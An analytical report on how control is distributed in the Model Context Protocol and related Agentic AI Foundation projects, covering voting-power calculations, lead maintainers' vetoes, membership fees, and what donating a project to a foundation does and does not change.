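A majority of the eight is five votes, enough to overrule a Maintainer. Changing the governance rules takes two-thirds, or six votes. If Carleton works for Anthropic and the company's four people always vote together, they need one outsider for a majority and two for an amendment. They can also block anything, because the other four cannot reach five votes. Three refusals are enough to block an amendment, so the three confirmed Anthropic employees could do that without Carleton.

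The number of seats is not always a good guide to a bloc's power. The Banzhaf index measures how often a voter's support is decisive, meaning that a proposal passes with it and fails without it. For each voter, you count the combinations of yes and no votes by the others in which that voter decides the outcome, then divide that count by the total for all voters.

Here the Anthropic bloc counts as one voter with four votes, and the other four members have one vote each. Those four can vote in 16 different ways. When a proposal needs five votes, the bloc is decisive in 15 of the 16, all except the one where all four outsiders vote no. Each outsider is decisive in only one case, when the bloc votes yes and the other three outsiders vote no. That makes 15 + 4 = 19 decisive votes in total, so the bloc holds half the seats but has 15/19 of the voting power, or about 79%.

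When a proposal needs six votes, the bloc needs at least two outsiders to vote with it, which happens in 11 of the 16 cases. Each of the four outsiders is now decisive in three cases, when the bloc and exactly one other outsider vote yes. The bloc therefore casts 11 of the 23 decisive votes (11 + 12), or about 48%.

If Carleton works elsewhere, the bloc has three of the eight votes and independent members have the other five. A one-third cap like Kubernetes' would reduce the bloc to two votes, because a third of eight is 2.67. The table compares these cases.

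| Anthropic's votes | Share of seats | Voting power when 5 votes are needed | Voting power when 6 votes are needed | What the others can pass without Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 50% | 15/19 (79%) | 11/23 (48%) | Nothing |
| 3 | 38% | 25/50 (50%) | 16/46 (35%) | Majority decisions, but not amendments |
| 2 | 25% | 35/125 (28%) | 21/87 (24%) | Both |

Carleton's employer therefore makes a large difference. The other members could outvote a bloc of three Anthropic people, but not a bloc of four. Three votes would give the bloc half the power over majority decisions, while a cap of two would bring its power close to its share of the seats. Google was in a similar position on Kubernetes' steering committee after the 2025 election. Most decisions there need four votes out of seven, so Google's two members would have had a third of the voting power with 29% of the seats if they voted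 together.

Anthropic's figures are lower when six votes are needed, but the company is no easier to overrule, because a higher threshold makes proposals easier to block. The bloc's share falls because it needs more votes from outsiders, who are therefore decisive more often.

The calculation assumes that Anthropic's employees vote as a bloc, but they may well not. MCP's rules require them to put the project first, and engineers at the same company often disagree about design. If all eight members voted independently, each would have one-eighth of the power. The four outsiders might also vote together. If both they and Anthropic's four employees voted as blocs, each bloc would have 50% of the power, and neither could pass anything without the other.

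The index also leaves out the Lead Maintainers' veto and treats every combination of votes as equally likely. But members discuss a proposal before they vote, so lopsided results are probably much more common than the index implies.

MCP could bring Anthropic within a one-third limit by adding people from outside Anthropic instead of removing members. If Anthropic has three members, one addition would bring its share to three out of nine. If it has four, four additions would bring its share to four out of twelve. The Lead Maintainers can already appoint Core Maintainers, so no rules would have to change, but the balance could shift again the next time a member changed jobs.

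Only a written cap would prevent that. Under a cap modelled on Kubernetes', at least one Anthropic employee would have to resign if the group stayed at its present size. If none were willing, all of them would lose their seats, including both Lead Maintainers. Anthropic's employees could also stop MCP from adopting a cap, because only a Lead Maintainer can propose an amendment to the governance rules. Six of the eight members would then have to approve it, and at most five of them work for other companies.

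## What the founding company keeps

Only MCP's two Lead Maintainers, David Soria Parra and Den Delimarsky, can propose amendments, and they have other exclusive powers as well. Anthropic has none of these powers as a company, but it employs both leads. The control it has kept therefore depends on what they can do and how much it can influence them as their employer.

### What a Lead Maintainer can do

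Under Model Context Protocol's contributor ladder, either of the two leads, "acting alone", can veto any decision by the Core Maintainers or by the Maintainers of a single area, and can appoint or remove Core Maintainers. No written rule says what happens if the leads disagree about an appointment.

The ladder's section on escalation limits leads to contested governance decisions and cases where the Core Maintainers cannot reach a decision. That is much narrower than a veto over everything, but nobody else in the project has the authority to enforce the limit. The project also expects leads to explain their reasoning in public, but there is no penalty for a lead who does not.

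MCP's leads serve for life, with the half-joking open-source title "Benevolent Dictator for Life". The Core Maintainers cannot vote a lead out for bad decisions, but they can declare that a lead who is unable to give notice, such as during a serious illness, can no longer serve. The ladder's rule on revoking roles for misconduct or long absence does not specify who would review a lead.

When a lead leaves, the remaining leads choose the successor. If no lead is left, the Core Maintainers have 30 days to appoint one by majority vote, and they run the project by two-thirds votes until they do.

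MCP may already have used this rule. Justin Spahr-Summers, who co-invented the protocol, was the second lead in December 2025 and has since become emeritus. When Soria Parra announced Delimarsky's promotion in April 2026, he wrote that Delimarsky was "joining me", so Soria Parra was apparently the only lead then (Model Context Protocol, 2026). He described the promotion as adding leadership capacity and did not mention a vacancy. But the rules provide only for replacing a lead, and a replacement needs no vote by the Core Maintainers. Soria Parra could choose another Anthropic employee on his own authority, although he may well have consulted the rest of the group. Anthropic's staff could in principle keep passing on the role this way as long as one of them holds it.

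### Changing the rules

Soria Parra wrote the rules on succession and amendments. He proposed them on 5 December 2025, four days before Anthropic announced that it was donating MCP. Until then, the project had no defined procedure for changing its governance. A lead now has to submit the exact wording of a change, with reasons, and allow at least five days for comments. Two-thirds of all Core Maintainers must then approve it in a recorded vote. LF Projects, the Linux Foundation company that MCP legally belongs to, must also agree.

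Soria Parra (2025), in *Governance Succession and Amendment Procedures*, argued that letting only leads propose amendments prevents "governance churn" and leaves the initiative with the people most invested in the project. He thought that proposals from any maintainer could make governance unstable, and that electing new leads could be slow and disruptive during a transition. He also rejected a 30-day comment period, partly because he thought five days would include at least one meeting of the Core Maintainers. But they meet every two weeks, so five days can easily pass without one.

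The two-thirds requirement is a weaker check than the leads' two votes out of eight suggest, because they also choose who votes. Suppose five members, including both leads, support an amendment and three oppose it, which falls short of two-thirds. If a lead appoints one more supporter, the amendment has six votes out of nine, which is exactly two-thirds. Removing one opponent would also work, because five out of seven is enough.

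Either move would be easy to notice and could drive other companies away, and nothing suggests that the leads have tried one. LF Projects could also refuse its approval, although MCP's rules do not list the grounds for refusal.

The table shows which decisions other people can take if the leads do nothing, and which ones a lead could stop.

| Decision | Who can take it | Can a lead stop it? |
|---|---|---|
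| Merging a fix to an SDK | That SDK's Maintainers | Yes |
| Accepting a change to the protocol | Core Maintainers | Yes |
| Appointing or removing a Maintainer | Core Maintainers | Yes |
| Appointing or removing a Core Maintainer | Leads only | Yes |
| Proposing a governance amendment | Leads only | Yes |
| Choosing a new lead | The remaining leads, if there are any | Yes |
| Setting the foundation's budget or admitting new projects | The foundation's governing board | No |
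| Building an unofficial feature or a fork | Anyone | No |

A lead can stop almost anything inside the Model Context Protocol project, but it is less clear whether a lead can force a change through. The project's governance page calls the leads "the final decision makers" but does not specify whether vetoing the rejection of a proposal would amount to accepting it.

Anthropic's donation left MCP's maintainer hierarchy in place. Model Context Protocol (2025) announced that the maintainer structure would stay the same and that MCP would keep full autonomy over its technical direction. In July 2025, when Anthropic still ran the project, Soria Parra had already described the hierarchy as "effectively how the project decisions are made today". Nine months later, he told the panel in Agentic AI Foundation's *MCP Maintainer Roundtable* (2026) that "little has actually changed" in the project's governance.

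### Does employing the leads give Anthropic control?

The argument that it does can be set out in six premises:

1. Both Lead Maintainers work for Anthropic.
2. Anthropic decides how they spend their working time, what it pays them and whether they keep their jobs.
3. Anthropic's commercial interests in MCP sometimes differ from those of other companies.
4. When they differ, the leads will favour Anthropic.
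5. Nobody else in the project can overrule or replace the leads.
6. Companies that dislike the result cannot realistically leave.

If all six are true, Anthropic controls the decisions it cares about most without having any formal right to.

Both leads work for Anthropic, but because membership is individual, either could keep the role after moving to another employer. If one left, Anthropic would still employ the other, who has a veto.

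Anthropic has power over these two leads' pay and jobs, but the threat of dismissal is probably weaker for them than for most employees. A dismissed lead would keep the role, and several competitors would presumably want to hire him. Anthropic's control over the leads' working time is likely to matter more. It can ask a lead to spend a month on a feature its own products need, without a vote in MCP. A lead who works with Anthropic's products every day may also come to favour solutions that suit those products, even if nobody asks him to.

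Companies' interests in MCP differ. At the April panel, Soria Parra said that the companies involved have different customers and needs. *How to Prevent Open Standards from Getting Captured Again*, published in the newsletter asimovaddendum, gives an example from before the donation. Anthropic added two features that make MCP more efficient, tool search and examples of tool use, to its own SDK instead of the protocol. This could make Anthropic's client work better than others. The article describes this as probably unintentional, and the features were still in beta.

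OpenAI did something comparable with its Apps SDK, which brings other companies' applications into ChatGPT. The SDK worked with ordinary MCP servers but placed new and poorly documented requirements on clients. A company with a popular product can therefore change how people use MCP without employing any MCP maintainers. Anthropic has this kind of influence, but so do OpenAI, Google and Microsoft.

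A popular product also helps a company in the formal process, because a proposal to change the protocol needs a working prototype. In the Agentic AI Foundation's *Where New MCP Ideas Go to Become Real* (2026), Alex Hancock, a Block engineer who works on goose and maintains MCP's Rust SDK, invited outsiders to try their ideas in goose first. They could then approach the Core Maintainers with working software and real users. goose had adopted MCP-UI, an early way of showing visual interfaces inside an agent, before MCP-UI developed into an official MCP extension.

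The claim that the leads will favour Anthropic is the hardest to test. MCP requires Maintainers to put the project above any employer, but this is a condition for promotion, and Soria Parra has been a lead since the role was created. Public reasoning would help outsiders notice favouritism, but the commitment to it has weakened. In July 2025 Model Context Protocol (2025) promised that "Meeting notes and decisions will always be public". The current governance page states only that notes on proposals "should be made public" and allows private channels for some communications, although maintainers must still record decisions on Discord.

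Under the rule on independent settlement of disputes, a Core Maintainer from Google, AWS or OpenAI could settle a disagreement between an Anthropic engineer and a Microsoft engineer in a working group. But a lead could veto that decision, and no rule requires leads to stand aside when their own employer is involved.

The Core Maintainers from other companies also cannot overrule a veto. They can make one embarrassing by voting openly for a proposal and leaving a lead to explain why it failed. This probably deters vetoes, since the project's success depends on the support of those maintainers' employers, but only if the leads care about the reaction.

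Leaving MCP would be hard for one company but much easier for several together. If Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and AWS all wanted a change that a lead had vetoed, they could build it into their own products. Together they also have enough engineers and users to sustain a full fork. Anthropic's employees would then have a veto over an official version that fewer people used. A veto is therefore most useful when the other companies disagree with each other or don't care enough to act.

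The argument correctly explains what Anthropic's employees could block, especially if only one competitor objected, but it does not show that Anthropic could make the other companies adopt something they all opposed.

### Have Anthropic and other companies clashed?

There is no well-documented case of Anthropic's maintainers opposing other companies' maintainers on an MCP decision, or of a lead using the veto. If such a dispute has happened, it is most likely recorded in pull request comments or the notes of the Core Maintainers' meetings.

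Rejected proposals are easy to miss. The summary in Model Context Protocol's *Specification Enhancement Proposals (SEPs)* counts 32 final and four accepted proposals but gives no figure for rejections. The *SEP Guidelines* make authors responsible for recording dissenting opinions. When a proposal is rejected, its sponsor notes the outcome on the pull request, and its author can revise and resubmit it or write a competing proposal.

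Some ideas never reach a vote. Proposals outside the priorities on MCP's roadmap wait longer and must meet a higher standard, so whoever sets the roadmap has considerable influence. Both leads signed the August 2026 version, *The New MCP Roadmap* (Soria Parra and Delimarsky, 2026), although they credited the Core Maintainers, other maintainers and working groups with developing it. The leads also have an advantage in starting working groups, which sponsor most proposals. Under MCP's charter template, a group and its leaders need the support of one lead or two Core Maintainers.

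People outside Anthropic have nevertheless made large changes to MCP. On 15 April 2026, Kurtis Van Gent, the Core Maintainer from Google, proposed deprecating three features of the original protocol. Sampling lets a server request text from the user's AI model, Roots lets a client indicate which folders a server should work in, and Logging lets a server send the client messages about its activity. A companion proposal would make the protocol stateless, so a server could handle each request without remembering earlier ones. *MCP Is Deprecating Sampling, Roots, and Logging* (Dumbris, 2026) called the two proposals together the most significant change of scope since MCP's launch.

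The Model Context Protocol project accepted the deprecations and guaranteed that the three features would keep working in every version of the specification released within a year of the one that deprecated them. So a Google engineer persuaded the project to retire parts of a protocol that Anthropic had designed. This is evidence against the idea that Anthropic's staff keep the big decisions for themselves. It does not show what would happen if they objected, because the leads did not veto the change.

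Block may have had more reason than Anthropic to object. On the day Van Gent filed the proposal, the Agentic AI Foundation published its account of Hancock's talk, which covered an experiment in goose that extended sampling by letting an application's own interface request text from the model. The team hoped to influence whether this became part of the specification. It is unclear whether Block's engineers opposed the deprecation.

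Van Gent also leads the working group on how MCP carries messages, together with Shaun Smith of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, the group has considered letting developers plug in other ways of sending messages, including WebSocket, which keeps a connection open in both directions. This would leave in place the decision by MCP's early team not to make WebSocket the main way to reach remote servers.

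Two other episodes ended in agreement after companies' needs had diverged. In March 2025, the Model Context Protocol (MCP) began to allow clients to send several requests in one batch. It removed the feature in June without a deprecation period, so anyone who had already built it had wasted the effort. A later MCP proposal for a deprecation policy cited this case. Large companies using MCP had raised the issue at a maintainers' meeting in New York, and the project now has a written procedure for retiring features. The other episode involved OpenAI's Apps SDK. After it, people from OpenAI, Anthropic and MCP-UI jointly proposed a shared extension for visual interfaces.

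These cases suggest that companies with enough users can get the MCP project to respond to them. They are weaker evidence about how often companies fail, because projects readily publicise this kind of outcome.

### The cases for and against a final authority

Soria Parra argues for concentrated authority mainly on grounds of stability and speed. A lead can appoint a successor without an election, and maintainers cannot keep reopening the rules. In the announcement of Delimarsky's promotion, Soria Parra also wrote that the governance model was meant to keep any one person from becoming a bottleneck, and that it had held up through two releases. Model Context Protocol's *One Year of MCP* also credits the governance structure with helping maintainers make critical improvements faster without breaking existing implementations.

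Both assessments come from the people who run the project, and neither separates the effect of the leads' powers from that of working groups and written proposals. The batching episode also shows that fast decisions can cause problems for others. It happened just before MCP introduced formal governance, when a small group made decisions informally and could add and remove a feature within three months.

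A better argument for a final authority is that someone has to be able to refuse additions. Each company wants certain features in a shared protocol, and every addition makes MCP harder to implement. Committee members might accept one another's requests to avoid an argument, while a lead can turn down all of them. The contributor ladder asks Core Maintainers to show "long-term restraint" for the same reason. Users also know which two people had the final say, although that accountability is limited when nobody can remove them.

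The argument against the leads' powers is that they leave the top of the project open to capture by one organisation. Soria Parra recognises this danger too, and tied membership to individuals partly to prevent it. If a lead's judgement declined, or Anthropic began to press its employees for favourable decisions, the other Core Maintainers could not remove the lead or propose a rule that would let them.

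Others doubt that governance is the main issue. Jim Zemlin, who heads the Linux Foundation, has argued that it is not necessarily bad if one company's implementation becomes the default, because in open source "dominance emerges from merit and not vendor control". He gave Kubernetes as an example. asimovaddendum quotes Zemlin and offers Android as a counterexample. Android's code is open, but phone makers that wanted any of Google's apps had to install all of them and make some of Google's services the default. The European Union fined Google €4.34 billion in 2018 over these practices.

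On this view, Anthropic or a competitor could dominate MCP by owning the products developers depend on, even if the project's rules were fair. But a company could have both this power and formal control over the project, and replacing the leads' veto with a majority vote would address only the formal control.

### goose: majority rule in a project Block started

Block's goose gives nobody a general veto, and its Core Maintainers decide by majority. Its first governance text was less open to outsiders. It defined the Core Maintainers as "members of the goose team", while the other Maintainers were to come from the wider community and could not merge changes into the main code. The accompanying list named seven Core Maintainers (Bradley Axen, Douwe Osinga, David Katz, Mic Neale, Alex Hancock, Zane Staggs and Jack Amadeo) and no other Maintainers. Since Block had created goose, all seven probably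 worked there.

The later rules, adapted to goose's place in the Linux Foundation, no longer require Core Maintainers to belong to the goose team. They differ from MCP's rules on most of the powers relevant here.

| Question | MCP | goose |
|---|---|---|
| Who can veto a majority of the Core Maintainers? | Either lead | Nobody |
| Who settles a deadlock? | The leads | Bradley Axen, goose's creator |
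| Who appoints and removes Core Maintainers? | The leads | A majority of the Core Maintainers |
| Who can propose new governance rules? | The leads | Anyone, by opening an issue |
| Who must approve them? | Two-thirds of the Core Maintainers, and LF Projects | A majority of the Core Maintainers, and LF Projects |

Axen's tie-breaking power is much weaker than a veto because it matters only when the others cannot decide. The project aims for an odd number of Core Maintainers, between three and seven, to make ties less likely. The rules give the power to Axen by name and do not provide for a successor, but a majority of the Core Maintainers could vote to change that.

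goose has no employer cap, however. If Block employed four of seven Core Maintainers, they could together appoint more colleagues, remove their opponents and, with LF Projects' approval, rewrite the rules. Majority voting protects other companies only once their engineers have seats. MCP gives its leads more power than anyone has in goose, but its Core Maintainers come from at least five companies.

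Goose's reliance on Block's staff became a practical problem in February 2026, when Block announced it would cut more than 4,000 of its 10,000-plus jobs. Estrada (2026), in *She joined Block to build AI. Weeks later, AI cost her job*, reported that Debbie O'Brien was among those laid off. O'Brien worked on goose and helped developers adopt AI agents, but she was not one of the seven original Core Maintainers.

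On 7 March, Block (2026) acknowledged that the changes had affected some contributors to its open-source projects and said it was making plans for each project, including "maintaining access for former maintainers where appropriate". goose's rules tie a maintainer's role to the person, not the employer, so maintainers who lost their jobs at Block should not have lost their roles for that reason. But the repository was still in Block's GitHub organisation, whose owners could remove people regardless of these rules. In April, Neale (2026) announced in *goose repo and site migrating to aaif* that goose had moved to a separate organisation under the foundation.

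At least two of the original seven remained involved after the cuts. Neale wrote that announcement, and Hancock was still a Block engineer and a Core Maintainer when he gave his talk in April. It is unclear whether the other five kept their jobs, but there is no public sign that any of them lost a governing role because of the cuts. Some of goose's support now comes from outside Block, since by June the Agentic AI Foundation was describing Abhijay Jain, a goose maintainer, as a grant recipient.

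Deeper cuts could have stopped the project from making major decisions. Under goose's current rules, Core Maintainers can lose their role after three months without contributing. If fewer than three remain, they cannot make major decisions until they appoint another, which they are supposed to do within 15 days.

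## What a foundation takes over and what it leaves

After goose moved to the foundation's GitHub organisation in April 2026, Block could no longer remove the project's maintainers by changing a setting, but the same maintainers still decided what went into the code. The Linux Foundation generally takes over the parts of a donated project that can have only one owner, such as its name, and leaves technical decisions to the people who were already making them.

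### What changes hands

The code is the least significant part of what a company donates, because its licence already let everyone use it. Contributors also keep their copyright, so the Linux Foundation has no more rights in an Anthropic engineer's new code than anyone else who downloads it. Model Context Protocol's documentation, apart from the specification, is under a Creative Commons licence that allows reuse with credit. The Core Maintainers can approve other licences for code and specifications, but only open ones.

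According to the Linux Foundation's *Community Project*, the foundation acts as the "neutral owner" of a project's domains, trademarks and online accounts, including those on GitHub. The Academy Software Foundation, a sister organisation that hosts software for making films, has more detailed rules. Its *Project Websites* requires the Linux Foundation to own each project's domain. The Linux Foundation also holds login details for the website and promises to use them only in exceptional circumstances.

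If MCP has the same arrangement, the Linux Foundation could in principle redirect modelcontextprotocol.io or lock the maintainers out of it. Ruby Central, which removed the RubyGems maintainers, is also a non-profit. An owner that sells no AI products has less reason to misuse this power than a competitor would, but the maintainers still depend on it not to do so.

MCP's legal home is LF Projects, LLC. LF Projects (2018) describes itself as a Delaware series limited liability company, a single company with a separate compartment, or series, for each project. Delaware law allows each series to keep its assets and debts separate from the others', so a lawsuit against one project need not endanger MCP's name. Participants in all of these projects must follow LF Projects' policies on matters such as antitrust, privacy, trademarks and telemetry (data that software sends back about how people use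 it).

Changes to MCP's governance need approval from LF Projects but not from the companies that fund the Agentic AI Foundation. Those companies have a say only if their employees are Core Maintainers.

It is less clear whether Anthropic has transferred ownership of MCP's name yet. Anthropic registered "Model Context Protocol" as a US trademark on 11 November 2025, four weeks before the donation. In February 2026, the directory Trademarkdir's copy of the US record, *MODEL CONTEXT PROTOCOL*, still listed Anthropic as the owner. In June, the Canadian trademark office (CIPO) still listed Anthropic as the applicant in its entry, *MODEL CONTEXT PROTOCOL*. That month, Trademarkdir's copy of another US registration, *MPC*, listed contact details for both Anthropic and LF Projects. This could mean that a transfer was under way, but the mark is recorded as "MPC", which may or may not be a misspelling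 of MCP.

A company can sign over a trademark before anyone updates the register, so these entries do not prove that Anthropic kept the name. But an outsider would normally check the registers, and half a year after the donation they did not confirm that Anthropic had transferred the name, the project's most valuable asset.

The donation did not change MCP's maintainers or decision process, and Anthropic, the founding company, kept some of the practical work. In Model Context Protocol's *MCP joins Agentic AI Foundation* (2025), Anthropic promised to keep investing in the protocol's development and to "maintain core infrastructure".

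### What a membership fee buys

The Agentic AI Foundation is a directed fund, a pool of members' money inside the Linux Foundation with its own governing board. It is separate from the series of LF Projects that MCP belongs to. Another directed fund, the Confidential Computing Consortium (2025), makes a similar separation in its membership agreement. A company that joins gets the rights set out in the fund's charter, while each software project has its own technical charter, which covers oversight of the code.

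The Agentic AI Foundation had these membership levels in October 2026. The fees are for companies that already belong to the Linux Foundation, and others pay up to $20,000 more.

| Level | Fee | Formal influence |
|---|---|---|
| Platinum (eight places) | $350,000 | A guaranteed seat on the governing board |
| Gold | $200,000 | A shared board seat, which Gold members fill by election |
| Silver | $5,000 to $75,000, depending on number of employees | Can nominate people for committees |
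| Associate (non-profits, universities and public bodies) | Free | No vote and no board representation |

The Agentic AI Foundation's governing board decides on budgets, strategic investments, member recruitment and the approval of new projects. Platinum membership guarantees a seat, but eight companies took all the Platinum places at launch, so no other company can buy one unless a Platinum member leaves. In July 2026, the foundation's *Governing Board* listed seven people from Platinum members and Zhong Wu of Shopify, who represented the Gold members. Block, the remaining Platinum member, had nobody on the list despite its guaranteed seat.

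Influence on the board is not proportional to what companies pay. The foundation's announcements add up to 50 Gold members by October 2026, assuming none left. At list price, they would pay $10 million in total and share one of the nine seats, while the eight Platinum members would pay $2.8 million in total and hold one seat each. A Platinum member therefore gets a full seat for less than twice what a Gold member pays.

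The board also appoints a Technical Committee. In *AAIF's First Quarter Success Story*, David Nalley of AWS, who chairs the board, writes that each Platinum member has one representative on the committee, which sets the requirements for new projects and reviews applications (Nalley, 2026). The committee meets every two weeks, and anyone can watch. In July 2026, the Agentic AI Foundation listed an Anthropic engineer as the committee's chair and a Microsoft engineer as co-chair, and Block's representative was the creator of goose.

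Platinum members' money therefore buys them a say in technical matters, but only over which projects the foundation accepts. Neither the board nor the committee can merge changes into MCP, vote on its proposals or appoint its maintainers.

The two bodies are separate, but the same person can serve on both. Nick Cooper of OpenAI sits on the governing board and is also a Core Maintainer of MCP, so he can vote on both the foundation's budget and the protocol. This is not necessarily improper, since he holds his MCP role as an individual, but he will probably bring what he learns in each role to the other.

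Money can also affect a project without anyone changing its code. The Agentic AI Foundation's board can pay for a conference, a security review or other work that one project needs more than another. Hosted projects also get paid GitHub and Cloudflare features through the foundation. The foundation has its own working groups, separate from MCP's, which propose solutions to shared problems such as how agents prove their identity. It has told prospective members that when an organisation sees where the technology needs to go, "we want them holding the pen". Members of every level can join the working groups, and Platinum and Gold members chair them.

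The Agentic AI Foundation's charter sets out its members' rights, and its membership page says that the benefits can change at any time. The foundation's website index lists pages for the board, the committee and the brand, but none for the charter, though the foundation may publish it elsewhere. Without the charter, an outsider cannot tell what majority the board needs for a decision, or whether a representative has to stand aside when the board considers a project from their own employer.

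### From three projects to ten

That last question has become more pressing as the foundation has grown. The foundation started in December 2025 with MCP, goose and AGENTS.md (OpenAI's format for giving coding agents instructions about a project). Before October 2026 it added A2A and two gateways, agentgateway and Agent Router, which manage the traffic between agents, models and tools. Four more donations brought the total to ten on 22 October, as Deutscher (2026) reported in *Agentic AI Foundation adds four more open-source AI tools*. OpenAI donated Open Responses, a common template for the interfaces through which programs use AI models, and Anthropic donated Agent Skills. Hugging Face donated OpenEnv and Alibaba donated OpenSandbox, which both concern the simulated computers that developers use to train and run agents.

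At least six of the ten projects began at Platinum companies, and half the companies on the Technical Committee started a project the foundation now hosts. An Anthropic employee was chairing the committee three months before the foundation accepted Agent Skills from Anthropic. The other seven representatives could have outvoted the chair, and the foundation would probably have accepted a format as widely used as Agent Skills anyway.

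Membership grew faster than the number of projects. The foundation began with 49 members and had 146 by February 2026 (Agentic AI Foundation, 2026). The Linux Foundation's *Agentic AI Foundation Adds 43 New Members* (2026) reported 190 in May, and the Agentic AI Foundation counted 247 in August. By 22 October there were 305, including the Gates Foundation, Royal Bank of Canada and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (Agentic AI Foundation, 2026). Membership had grown sixfold, while the number of companies with a guaranteed board seat stayed at eight.

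The foundation has since made it easier for young projects to join. Its chief technology officer, Manik Surtani, who was previously head of open source at Block, explained in *Catch Them Early* (2026) that the old rules required wide use in production. This kept out promising projects, he wrote, including a framework whose founding company still wrote most of the code. A new Sandbox stage accepts such projects and gives them standard infrastructure and a neutral home, but no funding or marketing.

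A Sandbox project has twelve months to apply for the next stage, called Growth. To qualify, it needs production use by two unaffiliated organisations, commits from at least two organisations over six months, and a written growth plan that a member of the Technical Committee accepts. If it misses the deadline, the committee discusses archiving it. Surtani presented this deadline as the answer to accusations that the foundation was collecting projects, and promised to publish the number of projects archived each year.

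The rule on commits is the clearest test of whether a project has outgrown its founding company, but it is easy to pass. A company could write 99% of the code and appoint every maintainer, and the project would still meet the rule once people from another organisation had contributed a few fixes. The foundation also expects projects to follow "open governance practices", but its guide for applicants does not define them. Surtani acknowledged that the two-organisation requirement was a judgement call and invited people to challenge it.

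### Why companies give projects away

Even a donor that keeps its engineers in charge gives up the project's name and some freedom to change course. *Why Companies "Democratise" Artificial Intelligence* (Osborne, 2024) examined what companies hoped to get in return for 43 donations of AI software to the Linux Foundation between May 2018 and October 2022. One was PyTorch, and the other 42 went to the LF AI & Data Foundation.

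Osborne collected 40 of the presentations that companies gave before donating and 37 of the blog posts that followed. Maintainers of 16 projects answered a questionnaire, and Osborne interviewed ten maintainers and two foundation employees. The table shows the share of the 16 respondents who considered each motive important.

| Motive | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Attracting new contributors | 100% |
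| Wider adoption | 88% |
| The foundation's support services | 87% |
| Open governance | 81% |
| The company's reputation | 75% |
| Faster development | 69% |
| Influence over industry standards | 63% |

With so few respondents, one person's answer shifts a result by about six percentage points, so the order in the middle of the table means little. The unanimous wish for contributors is more informative, and the interviews explain it. A maintainer of Ludwig, a machine-learning tool that began at Uber, said that companies prefer not to contribute to projects that a possible competitor started. A maintainer of ONNX-MLIR, a compiler for AI models, described donation as a trade in which the company gives up full control and in return expects a community to help it achieve its goals.

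Customers can push in the same direction. Clients of the consultancy behind Kedro, a framework for data pipelines, asked what would happen if the team that wrote it no longer existed. Another Kedro maintainer thought senior managers had agreed to make the software open source only because of this pressure.

The social motives included wanting to give back, since the companies' own products depended on open-source software. Several companies also wanted the credibility of the Linux Foundation's name, particularly small firms that few developers had heard of. Osborne also counts the move to open governance as a social motive, but found that companies mostly valued it as a way to achieve other goals, such as attracting contributors from other firms.

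The decision to donate a project often comes from developers. They made it in 38% of cases, managers in 44%, and people who were both in 13%. The Ludwig maintainer, who called the project his "baby", donated it so that it would survive a reorganisation and his own departure. A minor attraction for the Kedro team was being able to use Slack and Discord, which the company had made difficult.

These answers come from people who chose to respond, and no one replied for 27 of the 43 projects. Osborne was also a research contractor for the Linux Foundation, which probably made maintainers more willing to take part and may have made some of them kinder about the foundation. Osborne disclosed this, told interviewees that the research was independent, and relied mainly on public documents. The frank answers about self-interest suggest that politeness was not a serious problem.

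The study is weaker on Meta's reasons for donating PyTorch, because no PyTorch maintainer answered the questionnaire or gave an interview, and maintainers of other projects could only guess. One from Kedro thought that Meta wanted "to destroy TensorFlow", Google's competing framework, which had no open governance. Even if that was Meta's aim, it did not keep Google from joining the PyTorch Foundation's first board.

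### Two meanings of "vendor-neutral"

Anthropic's *Donating the Model Context Protocol and establishing the Agentic AI Foundation* presented the donation as a way to keep MCP vendor-neutral and promised that the project's governance model would not change. These claims are consistent only if neutrality depends mainly on who owns the project, rather than on how it is governed.

A project is vendor-neutral in a weak sense when no company owns its name, domains and other assets, and in a strong sense only when no company can make its decisions alone. Transferring the assets to a foundation provides weak neutrality. Strong neutrality depends on the project's rules and on who employs the people who hold power under them, and the transfer doesn't necessarily change either.

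MCP's legal form meets the weak definition if the trademark has moved or will move to LF Projects. If it has not moved yet, Anthropic still owns the name that every other company uses for the protocol.

MCP does not meet the strong definition, because either of Anthropic's two Lead Maintainers can veto a decision. Anthropic's employees may also be able to block decisions by vote. In February 2026, Nalley described Paul Carleton, the Core Maintainer whose employer was uncertain, as a member of Anthropic's technical staff. If he still works there, Anthropic has four of the eight votes, so it can prevent a majority but needs an outsider's vote to adopt a change.

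The Agentic AI Foundation, which hosts MCP, does much better on the same test. Anthropic has one of nine seats on a full governing board and one of eight on the Technical Committee, so it needs support from other companies to get its way on either. But these bodies do not decide what goes into the protocol, so the fact that competitors govern the foundation together does not mean that they govern MCP together.

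PyTorch's transfer was similar. The Linux Foundation set up the PyTorch Foundation in September 2022 to host the project, which kept its technical structure. According to Osborne, the foundation manages PyTorch's website, GitHub repository and social media accounts, and pays for hosting and events. Its first board consisted of AMD, AWS, Google Cloud, Hugging Face, IBM, Intel, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia. Meta therefore had one of nine seats, the same share Anthropic would have on a full Agentic AI Foundation board.

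The PyTorch Foundation appears to have separated funding from development less clearly. Osborne reports that its board members contribute to the project's technical development and roadmap and get early access to features. Osborne is probably referring to the work their companies do, since a board seat brings no merge rights, but the description suggests that members expected more than a say over the budget.

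PyTorch meets the weak definition because a foundation manages its assets. It also comes closer than MCP to meeting the strong definition, because its core maintainers voted for their current lead, while MCP's leads choose their own successors. Whether Meta could still make decisions alone depends on how many of PyTorch's core maintainers it employs and how they vote. Under its startup rules, A2A meets the strong definition more easily than either project, because eight companies each have one vote on its committee.

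### Credibility and power

The day after the Agentic AI Foundation's launch, Melvin Carvalho, a member of a web standards mailing list, called the foundation "a pay for access model", citing the Platinum fee and the board seat that came with it. Cornejo (2025) replied in *Re: Agentic AI Foundation* that fees at the World Wide Web Consortium and the Eclipse Foundation mostly pay for administrative and management staff. Both may be right, because a fee that pays for staff can also buy a board seat.

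A more serious charge is that donation gives the founding company credibility without making it share power. Some of Osborne's interviewees gave evidence for this. A maintainer of BeyondML, a small machine-learning project, compared the Linux Foundation's name to a badge that brings immediate credibility. A maintainer of Elyra, a tool for building machine-learning workflows, said that donated projects "are still driven by the main inventors" and that open governance mostly adds feedback from other people. The credibility comes as soon as the donation is announced, which may be years before outsiders earn any authority in the project.

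The Agentic AI Foundation's *How to Submit your Project to the AAIF* acknowledges that many projects are "technically open but effectively controlled by one organization". It argues that this is acceptable for a product but a liability for infrastructure, because developers need to trust that a shared standard will not change to suit someone else's plans. The foundation says neutral governance provides that trust and attracts contributors who would hesitate to invest in something a competitor owns.

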